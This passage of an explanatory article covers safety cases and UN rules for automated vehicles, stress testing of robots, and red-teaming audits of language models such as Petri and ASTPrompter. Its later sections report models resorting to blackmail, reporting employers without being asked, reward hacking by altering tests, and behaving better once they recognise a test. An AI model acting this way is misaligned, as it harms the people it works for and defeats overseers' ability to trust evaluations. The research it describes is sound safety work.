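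A safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The claim about hidden vehicles could support a broader claim that the car handles cut-ins, which could in turn support the claim that it is safe on motorways. The argument has to show why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes working from the bottom up, judging how well the evidence supports each claim before judging the credibility of the whole case. This would reveal when the van record is the only evidence for the claim about cut-ins.

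Monitoring can reveal failures that no test plan included. Waymo issued its recalls for flooded roads and construction zones after its cars had entered the water and the closed lanes in service. Finding failures this way therefore exposes the public to some of the risk.

Monitoring near misses could reduce that risk. In October, the Commission presented research on data from US drivers, covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The score is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. These are good results for simple measures, but most alarms would be false because crashes are rare. Each alarm could provide the source event for a new record.

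This approach only partly answers Sifakis. It gives authorities a workable way to decide under uncertainty, but a safety case still needs coverage to justify any claim that goes beyond the tests. The most defensible practice is to list the untested conditions beside each claim, then test them, keep the car out of them or explain why the risk is acceptable.

### What the UN regulations require

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under a 1998 one. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the working party developed them together to keep the technical requirements in line. Manufacturers have to provide:

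- **A safety management system.** It must cover the whole life of the driving system, and Alvarez (2026), in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, reports that it needs an independent audit.
- **Several kinds of tests.** These take place in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
- **Evidence that the simulation is credible.** A June amendment to the GTR, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. ISO/PAS 34506 offers a procedure for producing some of this evidence.
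- **A safety case.** It has to show that the car is free from unreasonable risk and can perform the entire driving task.
- **Monitoring and reporting in service.** Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report critical and significant occurrences.
- **A data recorder.** It stores safety-relevant information about how the driving system performed.

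The van record could contribute to the safety case. Its list of software and simulator versions would help an assessor judge whether the simulation was within its documented scope. Because the regulations rely less on pass/fail criteria, manufacturers will probably have to propose and defend their own coverage targets.

### Legal status in December 2026

The three sets of rules become binding in different ways.

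| Rule | How it takes effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 |
| GTR No. 26 | Each country decides how to put it into national law | Adopted by WP.29 in June 2026, with national steps to follow |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory national standard | Published in August 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |

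Some early reports were wrong about when No. 185 would take effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would do so about a month after the June vote, but the United Nations notification sets a six-month objection period. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption, although a country can accept it and choose not to apply it from that date.

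NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is next expected to begin incorporating some or all of the GTR's text nationally, and must give written reasons if it finds that it can't. The US has also begun updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

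The working party has also sent WP.29 guidance on how to apply both UN texts. The version dated 13 November, submitted for the session of 16 to 20 November, covers test environments, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment. An earlier draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, was meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations. The Commission's four coverage items would therefore help assessors question a safety case without becoming separate legal requirements.

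More changes are likely, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments. In September the working party also set up a task force on exchanging information relevant to scenarios. If companies share scenarios along with the conditions under which their cars failed, other developers could test for the same faults before they occur on the road in their own cars.

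In January, China's representative told the working party that the country's standard builds on the draft UN GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sifakis told Xiao that China's reliance on rules and compliance tests may slow development but will be an advantage in the long run, whereas US companies mostly publish their own statistics. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would make manufacturers and importers answer for traffic violations committed while the automated system is active. That would give them a strong reason to keep records of what the car did and why.

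## Using the method beyond road vehicles

Adaptive stress testing came to cars from aviation. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others used it to look for failures in ACAS X, the intended replacement for the system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. In 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* adapted the method to a car approaching a crosswalk.

Moving the method from aircraft to cars required some changes. Koren and colleagues explain that the search agent only chose random seeds for the aircraft simulator because it was so complicated. The crosswalk simulation was simple enough for an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to set the disturbances directly. The car search also gave credit for near misses, which the aircraft search did not. The researchers already knew that the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search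 exploited this weakness.

Scenario catalogues were developed mainly for driving. In a paper on how to compare adversarial safety tests for robots, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) describe how testers usually build them. Testers study police reports and driving logs, develop expertise and then design a library of high-risk scenarios. This worked for decades on simple functions such as emergency braking. Weng and colleagues doubt that it works well for more capable systems, because a scenario that is dangerous for human drivers, or for one automated car, may be easy for another automated car.

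Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to ships and to language models that make plans, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Driving research has also borrowed from language research, where rewording a prompt is a way to check whether the answer changes. *ICR-Drive* (2026) keeps the traffic fixed and rewords the instruction given to a car that a language model drives.

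### What a transfer needs

To use these methods on a new kind of system, engineers need a simulator, a model of which disturbances are likely, a failure test and a vocabulary for describing scenarios. A search can still find failures without the likelihoods, but it can't rank them by how often they would happen. If there is no vocabulary, the search returns lists of numbers rather than conditions people can read.

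| Need | Aircraft collision avoidance | Two-legged robot | Nuclear inspection rover | Audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Models of sensors, aircraft and pilots | Physics simulation | Dry run of the decision software | Another language model plays the users and tools |
| Likely disturbances | Known probabilities at each step | A range of pushes, without frequencies | None | None agreed |
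| Failure test | Two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally | Any part except the feet touches the ground | The rover accepts an instruction that breaks a safety rule | A judge model's score |
| Vocabulary | Two or three aircraft whose paths cross | Walking speed, acceleration, direction and force of a push | Waypoints, storage drums, radiation levels | Short instructions in ordinary language |

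Only the aircraft example meets all four needs.

### Robots

Weng and colleagues tested the walking software of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation. The robot tries to walk at 0.4 metres per second for ten seconds while the simulator pushes its torso for one second in every two. Each push combines a force of up to 40 newtons forwards or backwards with one of up to 20 newtons to either side. Both vary in steps of one newton, giving 3,321 different pushes.

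The experiment accompanies a theorem that seems to undermine adversarial testing. Weng and colleagues prove that if testers know nothing about a system, so that every possible behaviour is equally likely, all methods that choose from the same tests do equally well on average, whatever order or probabilities they use.

For example, a robot tested with a gentle push and a hard push may fall after only the gentle one, only the hard one, or both. If these three kinds of robot are equally common, testers need an average of 1.33 tests to find a failure, whichever push they try first. Starting with the hard push is better only if testers know that robots which fall after a gentle push usually fall after a hard one too.

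Testers nearly always know something of this sort, and Weng and colleagues accept that tests of a specific product are never a complete black box. The theorem therefore shows that a search gets its advantage from regularities in the system, not that searching is useless. Those regularities may not hold for another machine, so a method that beat random testing on cars has to beat it again on a walking robot before engineers rely on it there.

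Weng and colleagues also define when one testing method is more aggressive than another, by comparing the sets of starting states from which the robot almost always stays safe. Method A is more aggressive than method B if every state that is safe against A is also safe against B, and some other states are safe only against B. Stronger pushes or a higher share of falls do not by themselves make a method more aggressive. If hard forward pushes topple only a robot that is speeding up, and weak sideways pushes topple only one that is slowing down, neither method is more aggressive, even if one causes twice as many falls, and a robot that passed the seemingly harder test could still fail the other.

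To confirm that a set of states is safe, testers need an unbroken series of runs that start in the set and stay in it. By the same formula as for failure-free miles, 299 such runs give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of runs would leave the set. But Weng and colleagues assume that all starting states are equally likely, so the 1% applies to their test runs and is not a failure rate for a robot at work.

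Newer robots often take instructions in words, which adds another way to fail. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that learn, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a dangerous movement. For example, "Put the pan on the shelf" could be dangerous if the pan is full of hot oil. A filter that checks only the text would miss this, so they call for interactive tests in which the robot's actions change what happens next. For robots that work beside people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 already lists limits on the force, pressure and energy of contact with a human body, and these can form part of the failure test.

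### An inspector's question as a safety test

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for a rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. The rover measures radiation at a series of waypoints and must keep a set distance from the steel drums. Its decision software works with explicit logical statements about the world and with plans that people wrote in advance. The rover uses neural networks only for narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. A component called the Explainer receives the same information as the decision software.

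An inspector can pick a waypoint that is too close to a drum and ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" Without moving the rover, the Explainer then has the decision software evaluate the instruction to go there. If the software works correctly, it finds no plan that can carry out the instruction, and the inspector learns that the map shows Waypoint X closer to a drum than the rules allow. If the software accepts the instruction, the inspector has found a failure.

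Asking the rover for an explanation therefore also tests its safety. The answer is harder to fake than a summary written afterwards, because it comes from the same reasoning that would send the rover to the waypoint. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest checking each safety rule this way in simulation before installing the software in a robot. Engineers could also have a program ask about points all over the map, then move a drum and ask again. If the rover still gave the same answer about the drum's old position, distance to the drum was not the real reason.

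The dry run tests only the rover's decision. Suppose the rover must stay 1 metre from every drum, and its map shows one drum 30 centimetres from its true position. The rover will correctly reject a point 90 centimetres from the drum on the map, but it may also accept a point that is 1.1 metres away on the map and 80 centimetres away in reality. Finding that failure requires a test with position errors, which a model of likely disturbances can supply.

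Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, so it is not known how well inspectors would use it. The system also requires decision software whose reasoning can be run and read step by step. An inspector can ask a language model the same question, but the model generates new text to answer it, and that text may have little connection to what the model would do if given the instruction.

### Stress tests for language models

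*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a simulated car. The simulator freezes at one moment on a motorway. The model receives a description of the traffic and picks one of five actions, such as accelerating or merging left. The search agent can remove the vehicles' positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes from the description, add noise, shuffle the details, leave out worked examples, and ask for a cautious or an aggressive style. At least one of the four measurements must remain, so there are 15 × 2³ × 2 = 240 possible settings.

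The model answers five times in each setting. The agent's reward rises when the answers disagree or, in another version of the search, when they lead to a crash. The settings are already readable ("no speeds, shuffled order, aggressive style"), so engineers can easily turn a group of bad settings into a failure condition.

In a full search of 20 traffic situations, the five answers included at least three different actions in about 60% of settings for Llama 3.2, 52% for Dolphin 3.0 and 24% for Qwen 3. All three are small open models, and the best current models are probably more consistent. Searches limited to about 60 settings gave similar shares, from 18% to 27% for Qwen. These figures don't show that the agent favoured unstable settings, because 60 settings picked at random would give about the same shares as the full search. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a partial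 search is efficient.

Disagreement between answers is also an uncertain sign of failure. Two different answers, such as accelerating and changing lanes, may both be safe, and five identical answers may all lead to a crash. The results were also uneven at predicting where a model would be unstable in new situations, with scores from 45 to 88, where 50 is chance.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to text. The tested model continues a conversation that starts with harmless material from Reddit. A second language model supplies the disturbances, learning to add likely text that still leads the tested model to write something unsafe. The tested model's probabilities determine what counts as likely, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, determines what counts as unsafe. With this training, 39.0% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for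 the best alternative method and 2.6% when the second model had no special training.

The 39% doesn't apply to the chatbots people use, because the tested models were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Hardy and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an old and small model, to avoid the kind of text their search had produced. Its average unsafety score when another search model attacked it fell from 0.160 to 0.076.

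Both studies find individual failures more easily than they explain them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a language model's failure cases, which are single wrong outputs, from its failure modes, which are recurring patterns of wrong outputs with a common mechanism. A failure mode is close to what a failure condition describes for a car.

### Automated audits

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests how language models behave over long simulated conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An auditor model then plays the users, invents the tools and makes up their results, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Petri resembles scenario testing in driving, but it was probably developed independently, since Anthropic presents it as a way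 to automate work that researchers had done by hand.

In Petri, a seed resembles a functional scenario and a transcript resembles a concrete one. Petri has nothing like the logical scenario, which sits between the two and gives ranges of values, so one bad transcript doesn't show which details mattered.

Anthropic filled this gap by experiment for one behaviour, reporting wrongdoing without being asked. Some models did this when they worked as agents in fictional companies and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic then changed one factor at a time. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act on its own usually lowered the reporting score the most, from about 0.25 to under 0.05 for GPT-5. Making the company's leaders innocent or the wrongdoing less serious also lowered it. The results give a readable condition: a model is most likely to report wrongdoing when its instructions give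 it wide freedom, especially if the company's leaders are involved.

This gives the same kind of evidence as removing a red truck from a roundabout and rerunning the simulation. It also showed, as reading the original transcripts might not have, that models sometimes reported plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm.

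A later project at Anthropic shows why a model that passes a test also needs to be tested in similar scenarios. The company reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Its researchers then wrote new simulated deployments, ran them with Petri and again found concerning behaviour.

Researchers need models with known faults to learn what an audit misses. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have hidden behaviours. In one of its set-ups, Petri runs 106 seeds three times each, producing about 318 conversations per model, and an investigating agent receives the 50 that score highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. This selection could leave out conversations in which the hidden behaviour looks ordinary.

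### No agreed probabilities

Traffic engineers can count cut-ins on a motorway, but there is no accepted count of the situations a language-model agent will meet. The studies above either substitute something else for such a count or do without one. Chakraborty and colleagues weight the loss of every sensor equally, though they note that a penalty for unlikely losses would be easy to add.

Hardy and colleagues' substitute measures how likely the tested model would be to write a text, not how likely a user would be to send it. On their scale, where higher means less likely, provocative prompts written by people averaged 4.3 and text produced by the search averaged 3.7. Each score is also an average over the pieces of a text, so a passage twice as long can have the same score even though its exact wording is far less probable. The average probabilities that Corso and Kochenderfer reported for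 their left turns similarly obscured rare events.

Petri does not assign probabilities to its seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the library to 181 seeds, warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". It treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

Even a comparison between two models can depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of office scenarios and 2% of coding scenarios, and model B in 4% and 6%. If four-fifths of the seeds are office scenarios, A looks worse, at 8.4% against 4.4%. If four-fifths are coding scenarios, B looks worse, at 5.6% against 3.6%. Reporting each type of scenario separately is safer.

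*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) estimates the chance of failure per response by sending the same prompt to a model many times. If a model fails one time in a hundred, a single test will miss the failure 99% of the time, but 299 attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. This gives the failure rate in one situation, but not how often that situation occurs. Companies with records of real use could estimate that frequency for common tasks, much as de Gelder and colleagues did for cut-ins, though the estimates would go out of date as people found new uses.

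### Failure as a matter of judgement

A simulator can detect when two cars touch, but it is harder to decide whether an agent should report its employer. Anthropic considers such reporting inappropriate for current models, which often have incomplete information and misinterpret it, but accepts that it could in principle prevent serious harm. Llama Guard has a related weakness because, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge, it evaluates only the text, not the social setting or the people who will read it.

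Using more judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. For Petri 2.0, two auditor models each ran all 181 seed situations, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judge models from different companies scored every transcript. More judges don't help if they all apply the same mistaken standard, and the resulting 1,086 scores per tested model aren't independent, since they come from only 181 situations. Anthropic also advises reading the transcripts closely and not relying on the scores alone.

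Testers can also concentrate on failures that a program can check, such as a coding agent altering the tests it was supposed to pass. This makes results easier to trust but leaves out deception and many other failures people worry about. Checkable rules are also an imperfect measure of good driving, though the problem is milder there, because a good driver sometimes crosses a solid line.

### Models that recognise a test

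Driving software can behave differently in a simulator because simulated images look different from real ones. A language model can also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, so the audit would overstate its safety.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to make models less likely to recognize that they were being tested. It rewrote the seeds to make them more plausible, and it added a classifier that flagged anything unrealistic for the auditor to rewrite before the tested model saw it. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced the rate at which models mentioned being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures cover only what the models wrote. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much.

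The remedies also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought it more likely that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which had become too inconspicuous, than that the models had improved. A run in which the model misses the opportunity shouldn't count towards coverage, because the situation it was meant to test never arose.

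Text has an advantage over simulated roads because parts of the test can be identical to the real thing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to distinguish an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success. The rate of hacking did not change significantly. Recognising the test may have made little difference to this behaviour. The models may also still have recognised it, since the win rate would presumably be about 50% if a judge couldn't distinguish audits from real use.

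*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) adds two techniques for making audits more realistic. The auditor revises its messages in response to criticism of their realism, and audits of coding agents run inside the software that surrounds the model in real use. Anthropic offers the second technique as an add-on to Petri, whose development it has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Together, the techniques tripled the realism win rate, and the models mentioned much less often that they were being tested.

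Researchers could run each scenario twice, once as realistically as possible and once with an added sign that it is a test, and compare what the model does. This would measure more directly how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which greater realism alone doesn't show.
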